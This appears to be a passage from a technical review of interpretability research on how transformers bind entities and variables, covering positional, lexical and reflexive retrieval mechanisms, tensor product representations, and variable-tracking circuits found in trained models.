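The reflexive mechanism makes sense because attention only reaches backwards, although finding an answer by following a pointer to it sounds circular. Suppose a model reads "Tim loves tea" and is then asked "Who loves tea?" When it processes "Tim", it has not yet reached "tea", so the activation at "Tim" cannot record what Tim loves, and a search for "tea" would find no match there. But the activation at "tea" can receive a pointer to "Tim". The word "tea" in the question picks up this pointer and passes it to the last token, which uses it to fetch the name.

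All three mechanisms lead to the same answer on an ordinary prompt, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a counterfactual prompt that separates them: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They patched the last token of this prompt into the original prompt, which asks about Tim, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer.

| What the patch carries | Answer in the original list |
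|---|---|
| "second group" (positional) | jam |
| "Ann" (lexical) | ale |
| a pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | pie |
| nothing the model uses | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because it is also the right answer to the counterfactual, so the patch might have carried the finished answer. To test this, the researchers changed the counterfactual so that Ann loves cod, which isn't in the original list. The model did not answer "cod". The same patch one layer later, after retrieval, did make it answer "cod", so the model could name a food that wasn't in the list. The earlier activation must therefore have held a pointer, which had no target in the original list.

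The main experiment covered nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. All nine did two of the tasks, and two models did all ten, which ranged from musicians and their instruments to entries in Python dictionaries. The pattern was similar throughout. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone for groups at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There, the lexical mechanism mostly took over when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism when it was the first, as the direction of attention would suggest.

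Longer lists also make longer prompts, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with filler until they were as long as those with 20 groups. The results barely changed, so at these lengths the positional mechanism weakens because of the number of groups rather than the length of the prompt.

They then tried to predict the model's output from the three mechanisms. Let p, l and r be the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point. Each group i receives the score

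score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

A bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each support exactly one group. N is a bell curve centred on p, so it also gives some support to p's neighbours. Its width σ depends on p and is greatest towards the middle of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the weights and widths to part of the patching results for Gemma 2 2B and tested the formula on the rest. They measured the similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

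| Prediction | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| all three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| the positional mechanism alone, pointing at exactly one group | 0.44 |
| equal probability for every group | 0.50 |

The exact positional pointer does worse than a uniform guess because it puts all its weight on one group and is often wrong. The experiment shows that the position is not exact, but position still matters. With only the positional bell curve, similarity was between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item of the group the question asked for. With only the other two mechanisms, it fell to about 0.67. Many of the answers that no mechanism predicted exactly were also close to the group that the positional mechanism pointed to. The 20% figure counts only exact matches, so it understates the influence of position.

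These numbers also come from prompts in which the mechanisms point to different groups, unlike in ordinary text. In separate tests, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism and one of the others point to the same group, and the model consistently chose that group.

The mixture also depends on the architecture. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the analysis on 22 models. The positional mechanism had the largest share in the 13 models that use RoPE the same way in every layer. In the other nine, which treat position differently between layers, as many newer models do, the largest share went to the lexical or the reflexive mechanism. The positional share ranged from 22% in Gemma 4 2B to 65% in Qwen2.5 72B. To find the cause, they compared small models that differed only in how their layers treat position. Restricting some layers to nearby tokens did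 not lower the ratio of positional to other answers, but also removing position information from the remaining layers halved it.

### How much of a pointer this is

A computer's memory address is independent of the value stored there, and it is exact, so reading address 7 never returns part of what is at address 8. In transformers, none of the three binding signals has both properties. The order tag is independent of names and values, but it blurs into neighbouring tags. The lexical and reflexive signals are sharp, but each depends on a particular word.

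The order tag does well on the test of whether an operation works for any value. Exchanging binding IDs worked across many names and countries, and Zhou's vectors worked in lists with new words. However, all of these words were already familiar to the models, which makes the evidence weaker. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a similar exchange with entities that were not used to estimate the tags.

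Renaming gives a more mixed result. The order tag contains no name, so renaming should leave it unchanged. The lexical mechanism uses the name as a key. That alone doesn't count against it, because interpreters for many programming languages also look variables up by name. But an interpreter only checks whether two names are identical, so `total1` is no closer a match for `total2` than for `banana`. Enouen and Galhotra found that models become worse at telling similar keys apart when a change in architecture shifts them towards lexical and reflexive retrieval. This suggests that the match depends on what the names mean or look like. The reflexive pointer is the least abstract of the three. The pointer to "cod" didn't work in a list without cod, whereas a memory address still works after the value stored there has changed.

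These experiments provide little evidence about whether a new value replaces an old one, since each name in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lists has one value throughout. Order tags alone would not determine which value is current. After `b = 8, b = 3`, `b` belongs to both the first and the second fact, so the model also needs some way to favour the later one. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, report a small circuit of attention heads that updates bindings in this way.

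Models do use the results of one operation in later ones. The chain from Elizabeth to her favourite colour used exchanged tags, and in the stories about Bob and Carla, the information retrieved by one lookback was the pointer for the next.

The length of the list matters most in the causal test. With two pairs, changing a tag changes nearly every answer as predicted and leaves the rest of the passage intact. With 20 groups, patching in the number of a middle group produces that group's item only about one time in five. A symbolic description based on numbered addresses is therefore nearly exact for short lists but only approximate for long ones, where the wrong answers come from neighbouring groups. Feng and Steinhardt's own results suggested this. Combinations of binding IDs also worked as binding IDs, but the model confused two pairs whose tags were too close together.

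The blurred position narrows the search to a few groups, and a sharp signal picks one of them. A defender of pointers could argue that this combination matters more than the separate signals, much as engineers build reliable machines from unreliable parts by adding redundancy. In one set of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments, the model answered 98% of questions correctly before they intervened. But the combination still depends on things that would not affect a table of variables. Reordering a list of facts, or asking "Who loves tea?" instead of "What does Tim love?", changes which mechanism the model relies on and how well that mechanism works.

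### Facts lost in the middle

Language models tend to use facts at the beginning and end of a long text better than facts in the middle, an effect Nelson Liu and colleagues named "lost in the middle". The positional mechanism has the same weakness, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest the two are connected. They inserted filler sentences between the groups of a list, up to about 10,000 tokens in all, and repeated their patching experiment on Gemma 2 2B. Moderate padding changed the results little. With the most padding, the lexical mechanism was weaker and the first half of the list, apart from the first group, had almost no positional information left, so the model had little information for telling those groups apart.

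Zhou's geometry offers a reason for the blur. The order tags are points in the space of activations, and they crowd together in the middle of a list, while the first is the easiest to reach. Suppose that random noise shifts the model's pointer and that the model then reads the fact with the nearest tag. If d is the distance from the intended tag to its closest neighbour and σ the size of the noise, then

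chance of an error ≥ P(Z > d / 2σ)

where Z is a standard normal variable. With neighbours four σ away, the chance of an error is at least 2%. With neighbours two σ away, it is at least 16%. Crowding alone can therefore make a middle fact much less reliable, even if the noise is the same everywhere.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. The padding experiment used one small model and one task, and it measured which mechanism controlled the answer after a patch. It did not show that wrong answers about real documents arise this way. The weak region was also the first half of the padded list, not its middle. Researchers could test the explanation by looking at the errors. If blurred order tags cause them, a model that misses a fact should tend to give the one stated just before or after it. Models that rely less on position should make fewer of these errors and more between facts with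 similar names. Enouen and Galhotra's results fit the second prediction. Their small model with position information in only some layers did better than the standard design at finding several targets in a long text and answering questions about it, but worse when the text contained competing keys.

Even without long stretches of filler, models lose track when there are too many bindings. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models lists that assign a task to each of several entities, followed by some distracting text and a question about one entity. They measured the number of bindings at which accuracy falls halfway from its level for a single binding to chance. Among models with up to 3 billion weights, this number grew roughly as

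capacity ∝ (number of weights)^0.82

so doubling the size of a model would raise its capacity by about 77%. Size is not everything, however. In a coarser test of larger models, the Pythia family stayed between 3 and 6 bindings from 410 million to 12 billion weights, while Qwen2.5 3B reached the test's maximum of 24. Unlike the accuracy of a calculator that runs out of digits, the fitted accuracy curves of these models fall gradually, as one would expect if bindings interfere with each other, although Ravulapalli and Chadha note that the type of curve they fitted is smooth by construction and could hide a sharper drop.

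## How many bindings fit in one vector

When a language model reads that Alice lives in France and Bob in Thailand, each name and each country has its own token position. Sometimes, however, a model has to keep several bound items in a single vector. The period after "Cats chase dogs" is the first token at which a model has read the whole sentence. If later layers are to use the sentence from there, the period's vector must distinguish who chases whom. A plain sum of word vectors can't do this, because addition ignores order:

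cats + chase + dogs = dogs + chase + cats

Adding tags, as binding IDs do, doesn't help inside one vector. Suppose cats gets a subject tag and dogs an object tag. Once everything is in one sum, nothing records which tag came with which word:

(cats + subject) + (dogs + object) = (dogs + subject) + (cats + object)

Tags work in passages about Alice and Bob because the two sums stay at different positions. A model could also have a separate vector for every combination, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, like the phrase book Fodor and Pylyshyn described. That would preserve the order, but the model would need an enormous number of vectors, and nothing it learned about cats as a subject would carry over to cats as an object.

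### Multiplying words by roles

Smolensky's 1990 proposal, the tensor product representation, uses multiplication instead. Each filler (cats, dogs) and each role (subject, object) has a vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector, which gives a matrix. One then adds up the matrices for all the pairs.

Let cats be (2, 1), dogs (1, 3), subject (1, 1) and object (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes:

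```
cats × subject    dogs × object    sum
   2   2             1  -1         3   1
   1   1             3  -3         4  -2
```

"Dogs chase cats" has a different sum:

```
dogs × subject    cats × object    sum
   1   1             2  -2         3  -1
   3   3             1  -1         4   2
```

Retrieving a filler is called unbinding. We can find the subject of the first sentence by multiplying each row of its sum by (½, ½) and adding. The first row gives 3/2 + 1/2 = 2 and the second gives 4/2 − 2/2 = 1, so the result is (2, 1), the vector for cats. This works because (½, ½) gives 1 when multiplied with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector, which removes dogs. The vector (½, −½) retrieves dogs in the same way.

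Unbinding is exact only if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. Role vectors with two entries therefore allow two roles, and the verb would need a third entry. With more roles than entries, fillers leak into each other, though McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can still be highly accurate. The matrices also grow quickly. Fillers with 100 entries and roles with 50 give 5,000 numbers, while a vector in GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, has 2,880. McCoy and colleagues therefore use a more general form:

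vector = W(sum of filler ⊗ role) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for the multiplication above. W is a matrix that turns the result into a vector of the right length and may also stretch or rotate it. b is a constant. The numbers in the resulting vector look meaningless to a person, but a network can easily undo W if W preserves enough information.

When each pair sits at its own token position, an attention head can do the multiplying. Without the softmax, the head's output would be the sum of v(j) × (k(j) · q) over earlier positions j, which is what unbinding with the query q would extract from the sum of v(j) ⊗ k(j). Keys then act as roles and values as fillers, the interpretation given in *Attention as Binding* (2025). With the softmax, the match is only approximate, and it is closest when the keys are nearly perpendicular and the head attends to few positions. The head computes the products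 when it reads the pairs, so no single vector has to store them.

### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

Smolensky suggested in 1990 that networks might learn such representations on their own. McCoy and colleagues test this with a method called DISCOVER, which *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) had introduced for recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one item at a time. It has four steps:

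1. Run the network on many inputs and record the vectors of interest.
2. Describe each input as a set of fillers and roles. For the list Q M Z, the roles might be first, second and third.
3. Train the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the equation's output is as close as possible to the recorded vectors.
4. On new inputs, put the equation's vectors in place of the network's own, and count how often the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

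Researchers have to guess the roles, but they can usually tell when a guess is wrong. In ten recurrent networks trained to reverse lists of letters, roles based on counting positions from both ends of the list preserved at least 99.98% of answers. Roles based on counting only from the left did poorly, although they identify every list just as completely.

McCoy and colleagues repeated this with several kinds of network that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. Ordinary transformers made the test too easy, because each vector probably had to hold only the letter at its own position. They therefore built a transformer whose output half received only the vector at the first position, so that vector had to contain the entire list. With positions counted from both ends, the equation still preserved an average of at least 97.3% of this transformer's answers in each task.

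Two comparisons help rule out the possibility that the method would fit anything. Giving every letter the same role, so that the equation captures which letters are present but not their order, failed on all three tasks, though it did reasonably well on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. A scheme with 729 roles, in which a letter's role is the pair of letters around it, always did worse than the 21-role scheme that counts from both ends, so extra parameters alone don't produce a good fit.

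### What a period holds

McCoy and colleagues then examined the vectors at periods in seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. For each model, they trained a small transformer as a decoder to reproduce the preceding text from the period's vector alone. The decoders recovered sentences like "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. They typically got more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns exactly right, and more than half of longer sentences with varied grammar. So a single vector can hold at least three pairs reliably, and often many more with some errors.

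With suitable roles, the decoder did about as well on the equation's vectors as on the real ones, or better. For the longer sentences, roles based on word order fit much better than roles based on grammar, even when the decoder had to produce a grammatical analysis. So the period's vector seems to encode mainly word order.

A decoder can do well even if the equation doesn't capture everything in the vector. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, measured how much of the variation in the vectors the equation explains, using simple sentences with one subject, one verb and one object. It explained over 90% in models built to summarise a text in one vector, compared with over 60% in three ordinary language models. They suggest that training doesn't push a period's vector to represent the sentence as such. The model may use the unexplained variation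 even if the decoder doesn't need it.

The decoder is also a new network, so its success doesn't show that the language model itself uses this structure. For that, McCoy and colleagues turned to GPT-OSS and six tasks from four domains:

- **Arithmetic:** expressions such as 7 + −6 * 3.
- **Logic:** choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises.
- **Code:** predicting what a Python function returns, given two functions and two list variables.
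- **Language:** putting a sentence into the passive, changing its tense, or turning it into a question.

They replaced GPT-OSS's vectors at every token of the problem, in all 25 layers, and let the model generate its answer from the replacements. In the best equation, each token's vector contains that token and all earlier ones. Each role combines an earlier token's place in the problem with the current token's place, as in "subject noun, stored at the verb". The model did almost as well on all six tasks as it did with its original vectors. The largest average loss was 2.36%, in arithmetic. With its original vectors, the model's accuracy was 76% on the logic task and at least 94% on the others.

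The result describes how GPT-OSS stores a problem but doesn't explain how it solves it. The equation adds up one term per token, and no term depends on the values of two numbers together. The network therefore still has to compute the multiplication in 7 + −6 * 3 and run the Python function.

### Moving a word to another role

If the whole is a sum of pairs, a researcher should be able to change one pair and leave the rest alone. Take "The economists stopped the polite tourists". McCoy and colleagues subtracted the equation's term for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added its term for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS should then respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". They tried 31 types of edit, 100 times each, and on average 90.3% worked. These are some of the edits that changed a role:

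| Edit | Share that worked |
|---|---|
| swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 0.978 |
| move a letter from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
| move an adjective from object to subject | 0.980 |
| move a relative clause from object to subject | 0.958 |
| move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 0.892 |

The researchers also edited later tokens, because those carry traces of "polite" too. When they edited only the word's own token, replacing one word with another worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. In GPT-OSS, a word's identity seems to be stored mostly at its own token, while its place in the structure seems to be spread over several.

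Such an edit might change only a word's place in the sequence, not its grammatical role. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits that move an adjective by the same number of words but between different grammatical positions. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth to eighth place and makes it describe the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same shift takes it away from the object and into the phrase that follows. Each edit worked at least 94% of the time on its own kind of sentence. On the other kind, it worked at most 7% of the time with prepositional phrases like these, but up to 61% of the time with relative clauses. The roles are therefore largely grammatical, but neighbouring roles overlap.

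### Pairs the equation has not seen

None of this yet rules out the phrase book, in which each pair has its own unrelated vector. If the filler and role vectors have enough entries, the equation can fit such a network perfectly. McCoy and colleagues showed this with an artificial network in which they assigned a random vector to every letter in every position. DISCOVER fitted it well even though the vectors followed no system.

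They therefore withheld some pairs while fitting the equation. For example, the fitting data might include C in other positions but never in third place. If the network combines letters and positions systematically, the missing pair can be calculated from its parts. Otherwise, for a list with *n* unseen pairs, the best available method is to place the familiar letters and assign the rest at random, which has a 1 in *n*! chance of being right, or one in six for three letters. DISCOVER succeeded on an artificial network built from tensor products but failed completely on the one with random vectors.

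Most of the trained networks passed. Fitting the equation often required a penalty for using more entries than necessary, because without the penalty the equation tends to memorise pairs. In three of the language models, accuracy on periods with five unseen pairs was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it, where guessing would give less than 0.01. The table shows GPT-OSS's accuracy with two unseen pairs, where guessing gives 0.50. The figures come from the examples that McCoy and colleagues used to set the strength of the penalty.

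| Task | Without the penalty | With the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| arithmetic | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| logic | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| code | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| each of the three language tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On separate test pairs, too, arithmetic was the only one of the six tasks where results were not clearly better than guessing, so its good fit on familiar pairs is weak evidence of systematic binding. Among the small networks, the ordinary transformers that interleaved letters also did not clearly beat the baseline.

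This test used pairs that were new to the equation but that the network had seen, or could have seen, in training. A network may represent familiar combinations systematically and still handle new ones badly. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. They suggest that a network may develop systematic vectors only for combinations that appear in its training data.

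### Nearly symbolic

McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks realise symbol systems approximately, a position between eliminating symbols and implementing them. They call it limitivism, because a network would become exactly symbolic only in some limit, such as unlimited training or zero noise. One of their reasons is that the edits work 90% of the time instead of always. This is not decisive, because the equation is an estimate, and an edit with a slightly wrong vector could fail even in a network that handled symbols perfectly.

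Their other reason is that the decoder did better with the equation's versions of the period vectors than with the real ones, although it had trained only on the real ones. In GPT-OSS's middle layer, it reproduced 96% of the longer sentences correctly from the equation's versions and 71% from the real vectors. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors contain the symbolic structure with some noise, and that the equation gives the same structure without the noise. This is plausible, since the decoder must have learned to rely on something that the equation reproduces. But the equation starts from the correct words in their correct places, so it can also restore information that the real vector has lost. And what acts as noise for the decoder may help GPT-OSS predict the next word, which doesn't require repeating the last sentence.

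A flexible fitted model could find structure that the network doesn't use. This is a particular risk with DISCOVER, whose best equation for the code task had 3,771 roles, which the researchers chose from their own understanding of the task. They also acknowledge that a good fit shows only that the equation contains everything the decoder needs, and that it may contain distinctions the network lacks. The unseen pairs address much of this concern, because an equation can't predict new vectors from structure that isn't there. The edits address another part, since they change GPT-OSS's own answers. But the researchers made each edit in every layer at once, which overrides whatever the earlier layers would have computed. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-OSS can read the edited structure, but gives less evidence about how it builds that structure or uses it during the computation.

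In *A Bag of Concepts*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) studied sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats someone or is treated. In three models from the Qwen and Gemma families, a linear probe on the residual stream identified each person's role almost perfectly. The researchers then fitted a direction for the role and pushed activations along it. In two of the models, this changed who the model said was giving the treatment. If the direction carried the binding, the push should also have reduced the difference between the model's answers to the two kinds of sentence, but it did so no more than pushes in control directions. A fitted direction can therefore steer a model's answer without being what the model uses to assign roles.

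This doesn't refute McCoy and colleagues. Dawlah and colleagues tested a small part of the residual stream that other researchers had proposed for monitoring a model's thoughts, and they pushed along one direction at one token. DISCOVER's edits replace specific pairs throughout the input and produce specific new sentences, which is harder to explain as steering alone. Zhang and McCoy add that when one subject replaces another, the equation can predict the effects of ordinary activation patching almost exactly. However, a lookup table with a vector for each word as subject would predict the same effects, so the results on unseen pairs remain the stronger evidence.

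### A transformer built by hand

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) wrote a symbolic program and translated it into a transformer's weights, rather than looking for symbols in a trained transformer.

Their programs consist of rules, each with a condition and an action. The condition requires certain variables to have certain values, and the action writes new values into variables. In the transformer, each variable has its own subspace of the residual stream, and each layer carries out one rule. When a query matches a key, the condition holds, and the value vector performs the action by writing to the right subspace. The heads use discrete attention, so they don't blend several positions as ordinary heads do.

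The main task is to infer a pattern from one example and apply it to new material. After seeing "the program was translated by a compiler" turned into "translated (a compiler, the program)", the transformer must turn "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" into "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". Most of the work uses random strings of meaningless symbols so that knowledge of English can't help. A later summary, *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing in Transformers*, reports that the network performs the task perfectly. The researchers also proved that their programming language is Turing-universal, meaning it can express any computation a computer can carry out.

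This shows that a transformer of this type can, in principle, manipulate symbols exactly. Smolensky and colleagues know what every weight in their model does because they chose the weights themselves, and they changed the attention mechanism to make the rules exact. Training, by contrast, adjusts weights only to improve predictions, and it may arrive at heuristics that do well on the same examples. The researchers write that their work addresses "computability, and not learnability". Their construction does suggest hypotheses about trained models, such as that some subspace of the residual stream holds the value of a variable and that a head's query matches it.

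## How a trained transformer follows variable assignments

Smolensky and colleagues set their transformer's weights by hand, but Wu and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch, only on short programs. The model had no built-in memory for variables, and they traced how it found its answers.

### The task

Each program has 16 assignments followed by a query on line 17, such as `#z:`, which asks for the value of z. A shortened example:

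```
c = 5
d = c
b = 8
q = b
f = d
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, because a chain of three assignments leads from z to q to b to 8. The lines about c, d and f form a second, distracting chain of three. In the full programs, the relevant chain has one to four assignments, with each length equally common, and distracting chains may also branch off from it. The variable names are the 26 lower-case letters, and the values are single digits.

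In early trials, Wu and colleagues found that models used shortcuts on simpler programs, such as answering with the number at the root of the longest chain. To prevent this, they made programs with several long chains. When a new line refers to an earlier variable, the generator picks a chain with probability proportional to the cube of its length, so a chain of three is 27 times as likely to be extended as a single assignment.

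### Three phases of training

For the first 800 training steps, the model got about 12% of answers right, hardly better than guessing among ten digits. It had learned only that the answer is a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed near that level until about step 14,000.

In this second phase, the model chose its answer by line position. One heuristic gave the number on line 1, and another gave the number on line 2 if there was one. Line 1 is a good guess because long chains tend to start early and the line always holds a number, since there is no earlier variable to refer to. When the answer was on line 1, the model was right over 90% of the time, compared with about 65% for line 2.

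Accuracy then jumped again, to 99%. By the end of training, at step 105,400, it was over 99.9% on unseen programs, regardless of the answer's position or the number of steps leading to it. Five more runs with different random seeds went through the same three phases.

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer an explanation for plateaus of this kind. Let s be an attention head's match score for the token it ought to read, and A the share of attention that token gets. The signal that training sends to s is

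∂loss/∂s = A × (∂loss/∂A − average of ∂loss/∂A over all tokens, weighted by attention)

If an easier pattern already takes nearly all the attention, A is close to zero and the head barely learns to attend elsewhere. When the easy token's score is higher by 5, A is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. In small transformers trained on assignments, Zhao and Du found that blocking the learning signal from punctuation made variable lookup appear sooner, while adding noise to the signal from variable names delayed it. They reported these runs for only one random seed. The easy pattern in their models was punctuation, whereas in Wu and colleagues' model it was a position. The explanation may still apply to Wu and colleagues' model, since the equation doesn't depend on what the easy pattern is.

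### Following the 8 through the layers

Wu and colleagues looked for the route from `b = 8` to the answer by patching in activations from a run with a different number at the root. They patched one token and one layer at a time and noted where this changed the answer.

In a program with the chain `b = 8`, `q = b`, `z = q`, the number stays at the token 8 until about layer 6. Heads in layers 6 and 7 copy it to the b of `q = b`, and heads in layers 7 to 9 copy it on to the q of `z = q`. By layer 10 it has reached the z of the query. Three heads in layer 11 then move it to the final colon, where the model predicts the answer. One head in layer 8 takes part in both the second and third steps of a chain, which suggests that the number has a similar format at each position.

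To resolve `q = b`, an attention head has to find the earlier line that assigns b, so the vector at the 8 in `b = 8` needs to include the name b as well as the number. Wu and colleagues looked for the name and the number in the vectors entering layer 6 at the tokens to the right of the equals signs. Simple classifiers found 10 directions that predict the number and 26 that predict the name on the left. The researchers then swapped only the vectors' components along these directions between two programs.

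| Part of the vector that was swapped | Share of swaps with the predicted effect |
|---|---|
| the number | 92% |
| the variable's name | 87% |

So the name and the number sit in separate subspaces of the same vector. When processing a later line, the model uses the name to find the vector and then copies the number. Neither swap works every time, though some failures may come from imperfect estimates of the directions.

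However, the model doesn't seem to store a table of all current variables anywhere. Wu and colleagues trained probes to read such a table from the end of each line. At the best layer, the probes gave the right value for 31% of assigned variables and the right complete table in 9% of cases. They suggest that the model tracks only the bindings it needs, but that can't be quite right, because the query comes last and tokens can't attend to later ones. When the model processes `f = d`, it can't yet determine whether f will be needed. More likely, the model stores each binding on its own line and doesn't collect them all at any single token.

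### The shortcut that stays

The model handled programs whose answer is on line 1 differently. In chains of two to four steps, the number moved directly from line 1 to the final colon in one of the first layers, skipping the lines in between. The model was still using the heuristic from the second phase. In these programs, patching the colon at layer 2 changed the answer more than 80% of the time, and it continued to do so until the end of training. The line-2 heuristic, which had been less accurate, faded as the general mechanism developed.

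Wu and colleagues conclude that the model built its general mechanism on top of the line-1 heuristic. The colon receives the number from line 1 as a default, before the model has followed any chain, and later layers override it where it would be wrong. In the usual account of grokking, the sudden late improvement of a network that had seemed stuck, the network instead replaces its old method with a better one.

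The arrangement barely reduces accuracy on programs like those in training. Wu and colleagues also tested the model on programs with 2 to 25 assignments. Accuracy stayed high at all lengths when the answer was on line 2 or later. But when it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 assignments, including very simple ones such as `b = 8, q = b`.

The reason may be that a head finds the digit on line 1 by its distance from the final colon. Every line takes up four tokens, so in training that distance was always exactly 64 tokens. In a shorter program, 64 tokens back from the final colon is before the start of the program. This would also explain why accuracy holds up for lengths close to 16.

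It is harder to explain why the general mechanism doesn't produce the right answer instead. Perhaps it never learned to return numbers from line 1, because the shortcut already got those programs right and left little error to learn from. An interpreter that stored the answers to common programs would store correct ones, whereas this shortcut gives wrong answers when the format changes, even on inputs that the general procedure could handle.

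### Chains of four steps and more

Even in the training format, patching did not trace the longest chains to the end. In four-step programs, patches worked on the first two lines of the chain but had little or no effect on the last two. Yet the model must solve at least 99.6% of four-step programs, since they make up a quarter of the test set and it errs on fewer than 0.1% of all programs.

The number may reach the query by several routes at once, so patching a single position would leave the other routes intact. Or the last two lines may hold a pointer, such as the name b, which the query uses to fetch the number directly from further up. Wu and colleagues changed only the number at the root, which can't reveal whether a name is being passed along. Patching several positions together, or redirecting a line in the middle of the chain, would help decide between these explanations.

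The model also did well on chains far longer than any in training. Wu and colleagues tested chains of up to 13 steps, and accuracy stayed high as long as the answer wasn't on line 1 or 2. They see this as evidence of a systematic mechanism. The result is hard to explain by memorised patterns, but the step-by-step mechanism of the three-step example can't account for 13-step chains. The number would have to move 14 times to visit every line of the chain, then the query and the colon. The model has only 12 layers, and information can move from one token to another only once per layer. The model must therefore skip lines or guess well. Guessing is easier on such long chains, because a 13-step chain in a program of 16 assignments leaves only three other lines that could hold a wrong number.

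### Results on the five tests

| Test | Result for the small transformer |
|---|---|
| The operation works whatever the value | Passed for the ten digits, also when training left out 10% of the name-number pairs |
| Renaming variables changes nothing | Passed for familiar letters; no reported test of names absent from training |
| A new value replaces the old one | No reported test |
| Results feed further operations | Passed for chains of up to four steps, and apparently for longer ones |
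| The output depends causally on the representation | Passed in most cases, but the shortcut bypasses the chain when the answer is on line 1 |

The pairs left out of training are the best evidence against memorisation, because a model that has never seen `b = 8` can handle it only by treating b and 8 as separate parts. Variable names that were absent from training would be a poor test of this model, since their vectors would be untrained. The causal result lacks a control because each program contains a query for only one variable, so the success rates don't show whether the other variables kept their values after a swap.

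The fourth test covers more than chains, because a program may also calculate with a value it has looked up. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies how transformers learn to combine variable lookup with addition.

### Models trained on text and code

Training a model only on variable assignments strongly favors a mechanism for following them, whereas a language model's training data mixes assignments with billions of other sentences and lines of code. Davies and colleagues were the first to search for such a mechanism in a large model, and they narrowed it down to nine attention heads and one MLP in LLaMA-13B.

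Davies and colleagues used prompts that gave the values of x and y and asked for a sum or a difference. To separate the components that look up x from those that calculate with it, they searched for components that met two criteria. Replacing the components' activations with those from a prompt with a different value of x should change the answer to match. Replacing them with activations from a prompt with minus in place of plus should leave the answer unchanged, since looking up x doesn't depend on how it is used afterwards. The ten components met the first criterion on 84% of test prompts and the second on 82%. They did equally well or better on multiplication, which the search hadn't used. Without the second criterion, the search selected MLPs in late layers, which met the first criterion 93% of the time but the second only 11%, probably because they write the finished result.

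This is decent evidence of a shared lookup step, but the samples were small and included no chains of assignments. It also doesn't explain how the heads find x.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail because its models were designed to be easier to interpret. The OpenAI researchers trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all weights to be zero (about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models), so each part of a model connects to only a few others. In one task, a program first defines a variable as either a set, with `current = set()`, or an empty string, with `current = ""`. Later in the program, the model has to follow the name `current` with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

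The circuit Gao and colleagues describe takes two steps. A head in layer 4 copies the name `current` to the token `set()` or `""`. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name to find that token and copies the type to the end of the text. This closely resembles what Wu and colleagues found, because the name is attached to the value and serves as the key for finding it. But Gao and colleagues traced the circuit only in the version of the task where the variable is always called `current`. A head tuned to that one word would work equally well there, so the circuit doesn't yet show that the model can bind an arbitrary name. They also describe the circuit as only partially interpretable. Sparse models of this kind need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

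Zhao and Du report a binding subspace in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an ordinary model trained on code. They generated 1,000 random programs with the variables a to z and recorded the model's activations wherever a program referred to a variable. They then used a probe to select the 30 dimensions that best predicted which variable it was. When plotted in two dimensions, the activations formed a separate cluster for each variable, regardless of the surrounding code.

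The clusters are much weaker evidence than the subspaces in the small transformer. Zhao and Du recorded the activations at the token that spells the variable's name, so a cluster for each letter may reflect only the letter the model has just read. In the small transformer, the name was also encoded at the token holding the value, which is where a binding mechanism needs it. Zhao and Du also did not swap anything within their subspace to see whether the answers changed.

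Researchers tested attention heads with a task that hides one use of a variable in a real program and requires the model to supply the name. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got 89.0% right in Python. Disabling the eight heads that attend most strongly from a variable to its definition lowered this to 85.3%, while disabling eight random heads lowered it to 88.2%. The heads therefore contribute, but the model keeps most of its accuracy without them. Other heads may take over, or the model may often be able to infer the name from the surrounding code.

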